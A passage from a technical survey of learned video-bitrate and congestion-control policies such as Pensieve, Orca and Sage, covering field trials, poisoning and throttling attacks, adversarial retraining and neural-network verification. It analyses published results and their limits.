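Pensieve has also fallen short of expectations with no attacker present, as in the randomised trial that Yan and colleagues ran during 2019 on Puffer, their live-television website. Puffer cut six broadcast channels into two-second chunks and encoded each chunk in ten versions. Viewers did not know which of five algorithms was choosing their bitrates. All five ran on the server, used BBR for congestion control and had a buffer of up to 15 seconds. The main analysis covers about eight months, 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing time:

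| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Stalls per hour of viewing (s) | Picture quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Neural prediction of download time, classical planning | 0.13% | 4.7 | 16.64 |
| MPC-HM | Average of recent throughput, classical planning | 0.22% | 7.9 | 16.61 |
| BBA | Buffer level | 0.19% | 6.8 | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | Neural policy | 0.17% | 6.1 | 16.26 |
| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 4.3 | 16.01 |

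Pensieve scored 0.3 dB lower than BBA, the simple buffer-based rule, on picture quality, which measures how closely the compressed picture matches the original. Its measured stall time was slightly lower than BBA's, by less than the margin of error. Only 4% of the streams stalled, so even with more than two years of viewing per algorithm, the 95% confidence intervals for stall time extended 13 to 21% either side of the average.

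The results were different in emulation, where Pensieve stalled the least of the same five algorithms when Yan and colleagues replayed recorded broadband traces. They had also given Pensieve a fair chance on the live site by asking its designers for advice, training six versions, trying them on a few real networks and using the best.

Pensieve fell short on picture quality partly because it was designed to maximise bitrate, and its average bitrate was the second highest of the five algorithms. The other four received a picture-quality score for every available version of each upcoming chunk, so they could choose the versions that looked best for their size. A version of Pensieve with the same information might have done better.

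The training data explains another part. In January 2020, Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on throughput traces from real Puffer sessions and compared it with the original in a month-long test. The retrained version did better than the original but was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. Replaying a recorded trace leaves out effects such as changes in RTT, competing traffic and the lower throughput of small chunks. Artificial training hurt Fugu even more, and a version trained in emulation performed far worse on the real site than all the other algorithms.

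The Facebook test mentioned earlier also gave mixed results. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reported that its learned policy beat Facebook's hand-written algorithms in a week-long test on more than 30 million streaming sessions. Yan and colleagues point out that any change in stalling was within statistical noise.

Reinforcement learning has since done much better on Puffer. *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier training used too few slow connections. In its sample of Puffer traces, fewer than 6.5% had throughput below the average bitrate of the highest-quality video. On the rest, a policy can usually pick the best version without stalling, so it learns little about difficult choices. The paper's method, Plume, groups similar training traces and samples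 more often from the rare groups.

Gelato, a new neural policy trained with Plume, ran on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023. It stalled 81% less than BBA and 78% less than Fugu, and its picture quality was 0.15 dB higher than BBA's. Gelato also stalled 75% less than CausalSim, another algorithm in the trial, while a version trained on randomly drawn traces stalled only 45% less. The better mix of traces therefore removed more than half of the stalls that remained after the other improvements, with little change in picture quality. These results suggest that learned policies can perform well despite Pensieve's poor result in 2019.

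Unfamiliar networks are still a concern in recent work. *SABR* (2025) argues that most learned ABR methods train on too narrow a set of traces, and introduces two benchmarks that include separate tests on network conditions absent from training. Its method first learns to imitate good decisions, then improves on them with reinforcement learning. On average, it ranked ahead of Pensieve and two other learned methods. *SafeSABR* (2026) addresses Starlink satellite connections. To judge whether a bitrate is safe, it uses the chunk size, the buffer and a forecast of the capacity that the player can rely on. Both papers deal with natural variation, so neither provides direct evidence about deliberate attacks.

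### Ordinary failure and deliberate interference

A learned policy may perform badly on an unfamiliar network even without an attack. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that Pensieve works well when the test network resembles its training environment and badly when the two differ. An experiment that trained a policy on broadband traces and attacked it on a cellular network would therefore mix the effect of the attack with that of the unfamiliar network. If stalls were 6 seconds per hour on broadband, 40 on cellular without the attack and 60 on the same cellular connection with it, the attack would account for only 20 of the 54 extra seconds.

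Attacks and unfamiliar network conditions also require different remedies. More varied training traces helped Gelato on slow connections, but an attacker can search for any weakness that remains after training. A policy that withstands small changes to its inputs may still fail on a satellite link whose capacity changes in ways absent from its training data.

Attacks that increase stalls are hard for a service operator to detect because stalls are rare and uneven. Yan and colleagues calculated that reliably distinguishing two algorithms whose performance differs by 15% takes about two years of viewing data. Puffer collected about 60 days of viewing per day, so it would need 12 days of its entire traffic. A very large service could gather the same amount in seconds, but an attack on a small group would still be hard to see in its overall average. If an attacker increased stall time tenfold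 for 1% of viewers, the average would rise by only 9%, assuming those viewers previously had typical stall times.

An attacker can also exploit an ordinary mismatch between training and playback conditions. If a policy has rarely trained on slow connections, it is likely to choose bitrates badly when an attacker throttles a fast one. The attacker does not need access to the policy's weights or a precise combination of inputs. Throttling would reduce streaming quality even under a well-trained policy, so only the loss beyond that reduction can be attributed to the policy.

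### Federated learning and a poisoned update

Attacks during training do not require access to the victim's connection. One route is federated learning, which trains a shared model on many people's devices without collecting their data. A server sends out the current model, and each participant trains a copy on its own viewing sessions and returns the new weights. The server then combines them:

new shared weights = old shared weights + (λ/k) × Σ (participant's weights − old shared weights)

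Here k is the number of participants and λ controls how far the model moves in each round. Viewing and network records stay on the devices, which protects privacy but also prevents the server from checking what a participant has trained on.

Zhang and Huang (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Federated-Learned Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms*, build an attack called MAFL. One malicious participant takes the finished shared model, trains it to choose bitrates badly only in situations typical of the target's network, and submits the resulting weights. The model appears normal to everyone else.

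With the 20 participants and the λ of 0.1 used in the experiments, averaging moves the shared model only 0.5% of the way towards any one participant's weights. To replace the shared model in a single round, the attacker therefore has to scale up its update about 200-fold.

The experiments used a simulated player and recorded network traces. Of the 20 participants, one was malicious and one was the target. In the cellular case, the target used a mobile network and the other participants had broadband. In the car case, everyone used mobile networks, but only the target was travelling by car. The results before and after the attack were:

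| Participants | Stalls (s per minute) | Average bitrate (Mbps) | QoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular case, target | 1.27 → 7.81 | 1.42 → 1.48 | −0.22 → −4.59 |
| Cellular case, others | 1.92 → 2.28 | 25.69 → 25.73 | 22.06 → 21.80 |
| Car case, target | 3.08 → 6.34 | 1.49 → 1.51 | 1.01 → 0.69 |
| Car case, others | 1.30 → 1.33 | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.96 → 0.95 |

Stalls for the target increased about sixfold in the cellular case and doubled in the car case. The smaller effect in the car fits the attack's design, which depends on distinguishing the target's situation from other users'. A car's mobile connection resembles one on a bus or train, so there are fewer opportunities to degrade the target's streaming without affecting others.

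Zhang and Huang describe the effect on the other participants as minimal. That is accurate for the car case, but in the cellular case their stall time rose by 0.36 seconds per minute, or 19%. This increase doesn't show in their QoE score because they received about 25 Mbps of video, and bitrate dominates the score.

The QoE figures are also hard to compare between the two cases because the stall penalties differ about tenfold, so stall time is a better measure of the damage here. Subtracting the reported bitrate and switching terms shows that each second of stalling per minute lowered QoE by about 0.7 points in the cellular case and 0.07 in the car case. The target's QoE fell by 32% in the car case, but with the cellular case's penalty it would have fallen from about −1.0 to −3.4.

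The target's average bitrate hardly changed in either case, so the malicious model was not requesting higher quality all the time. It could do the same damage by requesting high quality at the wrong moments. For example, a player might have four seconds of video in its buffer and a connection that runs at 3 Mbps for one chunk and 1 Mbps for the next. Fetching a four-second chunk at 2,850 kbps and then one at 750 kbps causes no stall. In the opposite order, the large chunk takes 11.4 seconds to download and playback stalls for 4.4 seconds, but the average bitrate is the same, so a service that monitored only the average would miss the attack.

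### How realistic the poisoning attack is

One of the attack's two assumptions is that the server uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the combined update but hides each participant's contribution. Without it, an update exaggerated 200-fold would stand out. Zhang and Huang argue that rejecting outliers could also exclude honest participants on unusual networks, whose data is valuable. This is a good objection to a strict filter, but an honest update would rarely be hundreds of times larger than the rest. Even a server that saw only the combined update might notice a sudden change in a finished model, though it could not tell who was responsible.

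The attacker must also know the highest and lowest bandwidth of the target's connection and how often the bandwidth changes. Learning this about one person's home connection would require some observation, but public bandwidth recordings could provide reasonable estimates for a whole category, such as mobile connections in cars. The attack also suits categories better because everybody receives the poisoned model, which would fail for other viewers whose connections resemble the target's.

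The experiments also used only twenty participants. Zhang and Huang say that their results extend to any number, but the required exaggeration grows in proportion to the number of participants. With 10,000 participants and the same λ, it would be 100,000-fold. The experiments do not show how long the damage would last once honest participants resumed training.

Zhang and Huang left testing defences to future work. Testing each new version on recordings from every major kind of network before release would be an obvious precaution. This would immediately reveal the problem in the cellular case, but a test that reported only an overall average might miss such problems. In the car case, for example, average stall time for the target and the 18 other honest participants rose from 1.39 to 1.59 seconds per minute, a 14% increase, which is about as large as the margin of error in the Puffer trial.

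Puffer and Teams train the models described earlier centrally, on records of past sessions, rather than through federated learning. Participants therefore cannot submit altered weights, but they could still supply false data. Fugu was retrained every day on the previous 14 days of viewing, and anyone could visit the Puffer site. Automated visitors with deliberately distorted connections could have added misleading examples, although Yan and colleagues did not test this.

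Yan and colleagues' results suggest that a service in this position could reduce the risk by retraining rarely and examining each new version carefully, without losing much performance. Versions of Fugu trained between February and May 2019 performed about as well as the version retrained every day, in tests that ran until January 2020. The service would still have to watch for changes in its users' networks, since Yan and colleagues expected the older versions to become outdated eventually.

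### False quality reports in Pytheas

Pytheas, a system for improving streaming quality, learns continuously from its viewers, so false information can affect other viewers without any retraining. It groups viewers with similar sessions, such as those with the same internet provider or location, and collects reports of the quality they experience. It usually uses the option that has worked best for the group and occasionally tries others.

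Meier and colleagues argue that an attacker with a botnet (a collection of compromised computers) could join a group and report low throughput and poor quality. Pytheas might then lower the video quality for the whole group. An on-path attacker could get a similar result by dropping packets for some of the group's members, whose reports of poor quality would then be true.

The closer the options' scores are, the fewer false reports an attacker needs. Suppose 100 viewers give one server site an average score of 80, while another site would score 75. If seven of them falsely report a score of 0 for the better site, its average falls to 74.4, and a system that compared simple averages would move everyone to the worse site. The 93 honest viewers would lose five points on average, even though nobody had interfered with their connections.

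Meier and colleagues based this attack on Pytheas's published design and did not measure it. They propose that Pytheas check the spread of throughput within each group. If a few viewers report low throughput and the rest report high, either the group combines people with different connections or some reports are malicious. In both cases, Pytheas could treat the slow viewers separately so that they no longer affect decisions for the others.

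This check would easily catch the seven zeros in the example but would have more trouble with less extreme false scores. If each false report gave a score of 40, the attacker would need 13 of them to bring the average below 75, but they would look more like reports from honest viewers with poor Wi-Fi. Separating the slow viewers is still useful when the reports are true, because people with poor connections may need different decisions.

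The check does not protect against an attacker who slows everyone in the group equally. Meier and colleagues describe an attacker who sits on the path or controls the network and throttles traffic from one site of a content distribution network (a set of servers that hold copies of the same videos). All viewers using that site would truthfully report poor quality, so Pytheas would move whole groups to another site, which could then become overloaded.

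## Training controllers on adversarial conditions

Gelato stalled far less often once its designers had trained it on more of the slow connections that earlier policies rarely encountered. Adversarial training goes further by repeatedly searching for the conditions or false readings that hurt the current policy most and training the policy on them. Researchers have tried shortened versions of this process on Orca, Pensieve and Sage. The retrained policies mostly did better on the kinds of attack used in training, but sometimes performed much worse on ordinary networks. There is very little evidence on how they would perform under a new attack.

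Written out, adversarial training is a minimax problem:

min over θ of [ max over d in D of L(θ, d) ]

Here θ is the policy's weights and L measures how badly the policy performs. The disturbance d, drawn from a permitted set D, may be a set of false readings or a sequence of network conditions. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst disturbance, and the outer minimum is the training. Excess loss is a sensible choice for L when the network itself changes, because a policy can learn little from outages.

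Training on random noise, or on a wider range of networks, minimises average loss rather than the worst-case loss that minimax training targets. Suppose policy A loses 1 point under 999 of 1,000 possible disturbances and 60 points under the last one, while policy B loses 2 points under all of them. A's average loss is 1.06 and B's is 2, so training on random disturbances favours A. Minimax training favours B, because an attacker would always choose the disturbance under which A loses 60 points. Random errors may also fail to reveal a weakness. In Chen and colleagues' tests, random errors in the minimum RTT slightly raised Orca's utilisation, whereas errors chosen by an adversary lowered it by up to 8 points.

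Nobody can solve either half of the problem exactly for a neural policy. The practical method is to alternate between attacking the policy and training it, with a new search for adversarial conditions in every round. In one test, *AdvNet* allowed about an hour of computing time for a search. At that rate, a hundred rounds would take more than four days. This may be why the published experiments on congestion control tend to generate adversarial conditions once and retrain on them.

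### Genet's curriculum

Genet, which Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *GENET*, introduced, is a good example of training on better-chosen networks without training against an attacker. It describes a family of networks by five or six settings, such as the bandwidth range, how often the bandwidth changes and the size of the buffer. In each round it looks for the settings p at which the current policy falls furthest behind a rule-based controller:

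Gap(p) = R(rule-based controller, p) − R(policy, p)

R is the average reward over ten networks drawn at random with those settings. Each round, Genet tries 15 combinations of settings using Bayesian optimisation. Training then resumes with 30% of the networks drawn from the combination with the largest gap and 70% from the previous mix.

Genet's training closely resembles adversarial training because the gap is a form of excess loss, but averaging the gap over ten random networks hides rare failures. If a policy loses 50 points on one network in ten and nothing on the others, the gap is 5, so Genet would give priority to a setting where the policy loses 6 points on every network. An attacker would choose the network with the 50-point loss. Xia and colleagues aim for good average performance and say that Genet does not guarantee adversarial robustness, which they note can conflict with generalisation.

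On new networks within the range of conditions used in training, Genet's policies scored 8 to 25% higher than conventionally trained ones in video streaming and 14 to 24% higher in congestion control. But on one of five real internet paths, its congestion controller did worse than the rule-based alternatives because the path had a deeper queue than any in training.

Xia and colleagues also found that the conditions where a policy performs worst may not be the most useful ones to train on. They took a video policy that performed poorly on two sets of traces, one where the bandwidth changed every two seconds or less and one where it changed every 4 to 15 seconds. The policy was further from the optimum on the fast-changing set, but training on that set barely helped there and made the policy worse on the other. Training on the slower-changing set improved both. There may also be some gaps that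 no training can close. Aurora has to collect perhaps 10 to 50 acknowledgements before each decision, so when bandwidth collapses and acknowledgements slow down, it cannot react as fast as Cubic or BBR, which adjust with every acknowledgement.

### Gilad and colleagues' generated conditions

In 2019, Gilad and colleagues retrained learned protocols on network conditions from their adversary and reported that this made the protocols more robust in both video streaming and congestion control. Their abstract gives no figures for the improvement. Chen and colleagues overlook this result when they write that earlier work on hostile traces did not use adversarial training to improve learned controllers.

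Xia and colleagues rebuilt the video version to compare it with Genet. Their adversary chose the bandwidth for each chunk, and was rewarded for widening the gap between Pensieve's performance and the best possible, and penalised for changing bandwidth abruptly. Adding its traces to Pensieve's training produced a policy that scored lower than Genet's on ordinary synthetic traces, possibly because a penalty for abrupt changes is a poor measure of how hard a trace is. The comparison shows that Genet is better for average performance, but it did not test which policy would better withstand an attack.

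### Retraining Orca

Chen and colleagues retrained Orca on bandwidth traces generated by their CCLab adversary. The procedure was simple:

1. Start from the trained Orca model.
2. Put the hostile traces into a shared pool with the ordinary training traces.
3. Draw a hostile trace with probability 0.2 and an ordinary one otherwise, train on it for a fixed number of steps, then draw again.
4. Leave the reward, the network's design and the optimisation method unchanged.

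The results before and after were:

| Test traces | Utilisation (%) | Queuing delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile trace | 85.5 → 91.7 | 61.5 → 57.8 |
| Ordinary synthetic traces | 94.1 → 95.1 | 14.2 → 21.0 |
| Recorded mobile traces | 83.2 → 83.9 | 29.4 → 30.1 |
| Random traces | 95.6 → 94.7 | 12.7 → 12.9 |

Retraining raised Orca's utilisation by 6 points on the hostile trace aimed at it, with a slightly shorter queue. This put Orca above Canopy, which reached 86.7%, but still below Cubic, the rule-based controller inside Orca, which used 95.4% of the link with a delay of 51.3 milliseconds. Retraining therefore closed a little under two thirds of the utilisation gap between Orca and Cubic.

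After adversarial training, queuing delay on the ordinary synthetic traces rose by 48%, or 7 milliseconds, while utilisation rose by one percentage point. Chen and colleagues call the increase in delay moderate. It is unlikely to matter for a file download, but it is larger than the 4 milliseconds saved on the hostile trace. The baseline figures are also puzzling because they don't match the same paper's tests with false minimum RTTs, where undisturbed Orca averaged 81.4% utilisation and 4.3 milliseconds of delay on 14 of the 18 synthetic traces. The four missing traces can't explain the difference, because their average utilisation would have to be well over 100% for the averages to match.

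There are two reasons to treat the gain on the hostile trace with caution. The figures before retraining are identical to those on the trace aimed at Orca in the earlier experiment, and Chen and colleagues do not say whether they kept that trace out of the training pool. If it was in the pool, Orca may simply have learned that trace. They also chose the probability of 0.2 after comparing several values, partly by the results on the hostile traces:

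| Share of hostile traces | Random traces: utilisation (%) | Delay (ms) | Hostile trace: utilisation (%) | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original Orca) | 95.6 | 12.7 | 85.5 | 61.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.3 | 7.7 | 80.1 | 33.5 |
| 0.2 | 90.8 | 8.7 | 91.7 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 69.6 | 6.6 | 88.7 | 41.0 |
| 0.8 | 33.7 | 3.0 | 90.4 | 39.0 |
| 1 | 34.2 | 4.0 | 57.2 | 18.7 |

This table comes from the paper's appendix and conflicts with the main results. For a share of 0.2, it gives 90.8% utilisation on the random traces, while the main text gives 94.7%. If the appendix is right, retraining lowered Orca's utilisation on these traces by almost 5 points instead of 1. In the table, utilisation on the random traces drops at a share of 0.1, recovers at 0.2 and drops again at 0.5, which suggests that chance differences between training runs matter about as much as the share.

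The oddest result is in the last row, where Orca trained only on hostile traces used 57% of the link on the hostile trace, far less than before retraining. The unchanged reward may explain this, since it rewards throughput divided by delay and not utilisation. If the minimum RTT was 20 milliseconds, the original Orca's average RTT on this trace was 81.5 milliseconds, and its ratio of percentage utilisation to RTT was 1.05. For the policy trained only on hostile traces, the ratio was 57.2 ÷ 38.7, or 1.48, so this policy had improved on a measure close to its own reward. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for the result at 0.1, where Orca seems to have learned to send less and keep queues short.

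### Retraining Pensieve

The Princeton thesis *Robustifying Neural Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms Against Noisy and Adversarial Network Conditions* retrained Pensieve on false readings rather than on hostile networks. In this kind of training, the policy acts on the false readings but its reward depends on what actually happens to the buffer, so it learns to avoid choices that would be disastrous if its readings were slightly wrong.

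After retraining, the stalling caused by attacks dropped by 60 to 70%, but the attacks had increased stalling five- to tenfold. If an attack raised stalling from a normal 1 second to 10, a cut of that size would still leave 3 to 4 seconds.

In the thesis, one policy was trained against attacks found by projected gradient descent and another against attacks found by Bayesian optimisation. The second was more robust and lost only a little QoE. This fits the minimax account, because a policy can only learn to resist the disturbances that the search finds, and Bayesian optimisation had also found the more damaging attacks. However, each Bayesian optimisation attack takes more simulation time.

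### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to all these results is that an attacker can adapt to the retrained policy. The disturbance that was worst for the old policy is probably not the worst for the new one. Suppose a controller has three weaknesses that reduce its utilisation by 10, 9 and 8 points. A search finds the 10-point weakness, and retraining removes it. The old attack now causes no loss, but a new search would find the 9-point weakness, so the worst case has improved by only 1 point.

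Once a company has shipped a policy, an attacker with a copy can also search it for weaknesses for as long as they like. A fair test of the defence therefore trains a new attacker against the finished policy, with at least the same budget and the same limits as the original attacker had, and compares the damage. Genet handles a related problem during training by restarting its search from scratch after every update, because the most useful conditions can change when the policy does.

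None of the published results clearly passes this test:

| Work | What was retrained | Tested on | New attack on the retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Orca | A hostile trace aimed at the original Orca | None reported, in the main text or the appendices |
| Princeton thesis | Pensieve | Attacks on its inputs | Abstract does not specify |
| Gilad and colleagues | Learned video and congestion control protocols | Abstract does not specify | Abstract does not specify |
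| Xia and colleagues | Pensieve and Aurora, among others | Ordinary networks | None reported; robustness to attack was not the aim |
| Hè and colleagues | Sage and Pensieve, among others | Hostile traces kept out of training | None reported |

Hè and colleagues repeated their search only against a controller with their own defence, which uses rules to correct the policy's output without changing the policy's weights. They did not repeat it against the retrained policies they compared with this defence, so the comparison is incomplete on this point.

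Without training a new adversary, Chen and colleagues could have tested the retrained Orca on the five hostile traces aimed at other controllers. They report no result for it on the trace aimed at Illinois, where the original Orca had its lowest utilisation, 83.5%. A good score on that trace would show that the improvement extends beyond one trace, but it would not rule out worse conditions.

### The cost on ordinary networks

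Some loss of ordinary performance is unavoidable when an attacker can falsify readings, because different situations can then look the same to the policy. For example, a 48 Mbps link might have a current RTT of 60 milliseconds and a minimum RTT that reads 40 but may be off by up to 50%. The true minimum could be anything from about 27 to 60 milliseconds, so the right window could be anything from 107 packets, if the queue is adding 33 milliseconds, to 240, if the queue is empty. Unless its other inputs reveal the true minimum, a policy trained for the worst case has to compromise, and its window will often be wrong when the reading is correct and 160 packets would have been best.

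When bandwidth is hostile, the controller's readings are accurate but future bandwidth is hard to predict. A policy trained mostly on links whose bandwidth collapses soon after a peak may learn to hold back at every peak. This may explain why Orca, trained with a hostile share of 0.8, used only a third of the link on random traces.

Hè and colleagues measured the trade-off for Sage, using hostile traces from several search methods. The figures below are their normalised measure of avoidable loss, on which lower is better:

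| Training | Ordinary traces | Traces from Hè and colleagues' search | Random search | Gilad and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Sage | 0.009 | 0.288 | 0.167 | 0.150 |
| Further training on all hostile types | 0.136 | 0.141 | 0.069 | 0.131 |
| Genet's curriculum | 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.119 |

Further training halved Sage's loss on the hardest traces but made its loss on ordinary traces 15 times as large. Sage had been excellent on ordinary networks and poor on hostile ones, and it became mediocre on nearly everything. An operator whose network is rarely attacked would be better off with the original version.

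Retraining might have worked better here with different data. The training mix that Hè and colleagues list contains only hostile and randomly generated traces, whereas four in five of the draws in Orca's retraining were ordinary. Sage also learns from recordings, so they trained it on recordings of its own behaviour on the hostile traces. Recordings of a failing controller probably contain few examples of what it should have done. Adding ordinary traces is the obvious remedy, but it doesn't always help. Genet's performance got worse when Xia and colleagues reserved a minimum share of its training for networks drawn at random from the full range.

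### From one kind of perturbation to another

Training can make a policy more robust to one kind of disturbance but less robust to another. For example, Hè and colleagues found that Genet's curriculum cut Pensieve's avoidable loss on Genet's own traces by 61%, but more than doubled it on the traces from Hè and colleagues' search. Training on one kind of disturbance may not even improve robustness to that kind. When Hè's team trained Sage further on traces made by Gilad and colleagues' method, its loss on unseen traces of that type rose from 0.150 to 0.181.

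The abstract of the Princeton thesis reports a more favourable result, that the retrained Pensieve performed well under perturbations that were not in its training. How far this result generalises depends on what those perturbations were. A policy trained on input errors of up to 10% may well handle a different pattern of errors of the same size. But training on small errors helps little against throttling, because throttling can change the readings by far more than 10% and the changed readings are still accurate.

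Orca's retraining probably did little for its other known weaknesses, because the hostile traces varied only the bandwidth and kept the link delay at 10 milliseconds. Mazilu and colleagues had seen Orca's sending rate collapse when the base RTT jumped, and the retraining would not have taught it to recover. Chen and colleagues report no test of the retrained policy with a changing link delay or a false minimum RTT, so an on-path attacker who gains less from varying the bandwidth might do just as much damage by delaying packets.

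## Proving how a controller behaves over a range of inputs

Retraining removes known weaknesses, but further searching may reveal others. For small neural networks, a program called a verifier can sometimes prove that no input within stated limits leads to a specified kind of bad output. Researchers have obtained such proofs for Pensieve and Aurora, and have used a related method to train a version of Orca. How much protection a proof gives depends on which inputs it covers and whether the output it rules out is the harmful one.

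### How a proof differs from a test

A test runs a policy on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. Trying just ten values for each of Pensieve's 25 inputs, in every combination, would take 10²⁵ runs, so testers can only sample. A verifier takes the network's weights, a condition on the inputs and a description of the unwanted output, and looks for an input that meets the condition and produces that output. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) explains that the verifier either returns such an input, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists. Verifiers often run out of time before they can do either.

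A proof is possible because these networks have a simple structure. Each layer computes weighted sums and then usually applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. If we know which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose worst value over a given range of inputs is easy to find. But even a small network can have many combinations of zero and non-zero outputs. The version of Aurora that Amir, Schapira and Katz verified has a single hidden layer of 48 units, which allows up to 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion). Verifiers avoid most of this work by ruling out many combinations at once, for example by showing that a unit's weighted sum can never be negative within the permitted range. Controllers suit this method because their networks are small and each input has a clear meaning.

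### Extreme cases chosen by hand

Early work on controllers verified what Zangooei and colleagues call point properties. A point property states what the policy must or must not do in one situation, with the inputs fixed or confined to a narrow range. For example, Pensieve must not request 4,300 kbps when its buffer is nearly empty and recent downloads were slow.

The tool whiRL checked several such properties. According to Amir, Schapira and Katz, two of whom helped to build it, the first version found that Aurora could lower its sending rate after a history of no loss and almost no queuing, and that Pensieve could fail to move to a high bitrate before the end of a video, even with fast downloads and plenty of video in the buffer. It found no violation in Pensieve's behaviour after slow downloads, but could not prove that none existed.

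The second version, whiRL 2.0, produced that proof in about 20 minutes. The proof shows that Pensieve never gives the top bitrate the highest score when the player has 4 seconds of video in its buffer and its last eight chunks all took equally long to download, between 4 and 15 seconds each. The throughput readings have to match the download times, so the proof does not depend on contradictory inputs.

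Amir and colleagues describe the property as a requirement to lower the resolution after poor network conditions, but the verifier checked only that some other bitrate scored higher than the 4,300 kbps option. A policy that chose 2,850 kbps would pass. If a four-second chunk at 750 kbps has taken 15 seconds, the connection is running at 0.2 Mbps, and a chunk at 2,850 kbps would take 57 seconds. The proof also does not cover uneven histories, such as seven quick downloads and a slow one, which an attacker can produce by throttling the player at a chosen moment.

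### Comparing two copies of a policy

Point properties have a more basic limitation, which is that somebody has to think of every point worth checking and know the right answer there. Nobody has a list of correct bitrates for all the situations a player may meet. Zangooei and colleagues therefore built diffRL, a tool that checks symbolic properties, which apply to a whole range of inputs. A symbolic property does not specify the right action. It limits how far the action may differ between two related inputs:

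for every x in X and every permitted s: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

X is the range of inputs, s is a list of small changes to them, f compares the two actions, and d is the tolerance. In a robustness property, every input may change by up to ε in either direction:

|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d, if −ε ≤ sᵢ ≤ ε for every input i

This is a limit on what an attacker in the state-adversarial model could achieve in one decision, if the attacker may alter each reading by up to ε. A monotonicity property concerns a single input that can only go up. For an action that should rise with input i, such as a bitrate that should rise with throughput, it is

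π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ d, if 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ εᵢ and all other inputs stay the same

(Zangooei and colleagues' general formula has the two actions in the opposite order, which is the version for an action that should fall.)

To check such a property, diffRL gives the verifier two copies of the same network, one receiving x and the other x + s. Verification is difficult when the highest of Pensieve's six scores isn't fixed in advance, so diffRL makes a separate query for each forbidden pair of choices. One query might look for an input where the copy receiving x picks 4,300 kbps and the copy receiving x + s, which has slightly higher throughput, picks 300 kbps. The property holds if the verifier shows that every forbidden pair is impossible, and fails if it finds an example of any of them.

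The tests were lenient. The six forbidden pairs for the throughput property are all drops of three or more levels, so a policy that dropped two levels, from 4,300 to 1,850 kbps, because throughput had improved would still pass. The permitted changes to the inputs were also small, at 0.01 on the network's input scale. If that scale measures the buffer in units of ten seconds, as whiRL's does, 0.01 is a tenth of a second. By comparison, the 10% errors in the Princeton thesis could shift an 8-second buffer reading by 0.8 seconds.

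### What diffRL found

Zangooei and colleagues tested two versions of Pensieve, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, at several stages of training. They checked three properties: neither higher throughput nor a fuller buffer should lead to a much lower bitrate, and small errors in all the inputs should not change the bitrate much. Each query had a ten-minute limit.

When the inputs could vary over the middle 60 to 80% of their ranges, the solvers settled most queries, and most of the answers for the buffer and robustness properties were proofs of safety. With the full ranges, many more queries timed out, particularly for robustness. The throughput property failed often early in training and less often later, but the larger network still had a few violations at the end. Some queries that were safe at one stage of training became unsafe later. A proof therefore applies only to the weights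 that the verifier examined, and a service that retrains its model has to repeat the verification.

The violations of the throughput property matter for security because an attacker who can only slow the connection down, and who wants to cause stalls through Pensieve's readings, needs a case in which lower throughput leads to a higher bitrate. In each violation, higher throughput leads to a much lower bitrate, so moving from the higher throughput to the lower one raises the bitrate. The counterexamples show that such inputs exist for at least one trained Pensieve, but not that an attacker could produce them, because diffRL changed the throughput readings without changing the download times.

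Aurora outputs a number instead of choosing from a list, so Zangooei and colleagues looked for cases in which a small change in the inputs turned a clear increase in the sending rate into a clear decrease. They used a version of Aurora with nine inputs, which had ReLUs in place of the original's smoother functions because many verifiers cannot handle those. The results came from three solvers of different types:

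| Property | Middle 70% of each input's range | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| More delivered packets should not turn an increase into a decrease | Proved by all three solvers | Violated; two solvers timed out |
| Lower latency should not turn an increase into a decrease | Proved by all three solvers | Violated; two solvers timed out |
| Small errors should not reverse the direction | Proved by all three solvers | Violated; two solvers timed out |

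The 70% limit applies to each input separately, so with nine inputs the region covered is 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the input space by volume. For Pensieve, even if the six chunk sizes are fixed, 80% of each remaining range comes to less than 2% of the volume. Volume is a crude measure because real observations are not spread evenly, but the excluded parts include the emptiest buffers, slowest downloads and heaviest losses, which are the conditions an attacker would try to create.

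The harm from one of Aurora's violations may be small, though. A violation required the network's output to go from at least 0.25 to −0.25 or below. With Aurora's original step size, an output of 0.25 changes the sending rate by about 0.6%, so the smallest violation replaces a 0.6% increase with a 0.6% decrease. A change that small would matter only if it happened repeatedly. In a third system, which allocates capacity in mobile networks, a change of 0.001 in the inputs moved the allocation from 3 of 30 units to 29. The danger of a violation depends on how much one output can change, so Orca, which can quadruple its window in a single decision, needs checking more than Aurora.

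The smaller Pensieve network earned almost the same reward as the larger one and left about 45% fewer queries unresolved. A designer can therefore obtain more proofs by choosing a smaller network, apparently with little loss of reward. Using several solvers also helps resolve more queries. For the larger network, about 60% of the resolved queries could be settled by only one of the two applicable solvers.

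### Interval propagation

Solvers that need up to ten minutes per query are too slow to run at every step of training. Interval propagation is much faster but less precise. It describes the inputs as a box, with a centre and a maximum deviation for each input, and calculates how each layer transforms the box.

For a layer with weights W, the new centre is W times the old centre, and the new deviation is the absolute values of W times the old deviations. Take a single unit with weights (2, −1), inputs centred on (0.5, 0.2) and deviations of (0.05, 0.01):

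- centre: 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.80
- deviation: 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.11

The output lies between 0.69 and 0.91. A ReLU would pass this interval to the next layer unchanged because all of it is positive. If the permitted range for the output is 0.70 to 1.00, the proof fails because the interval includes values between 0.69 and 0.70. The part from 0.70 to 0.91 complies and makes up about 95% of the interval (0.21 ÷ 0.22).

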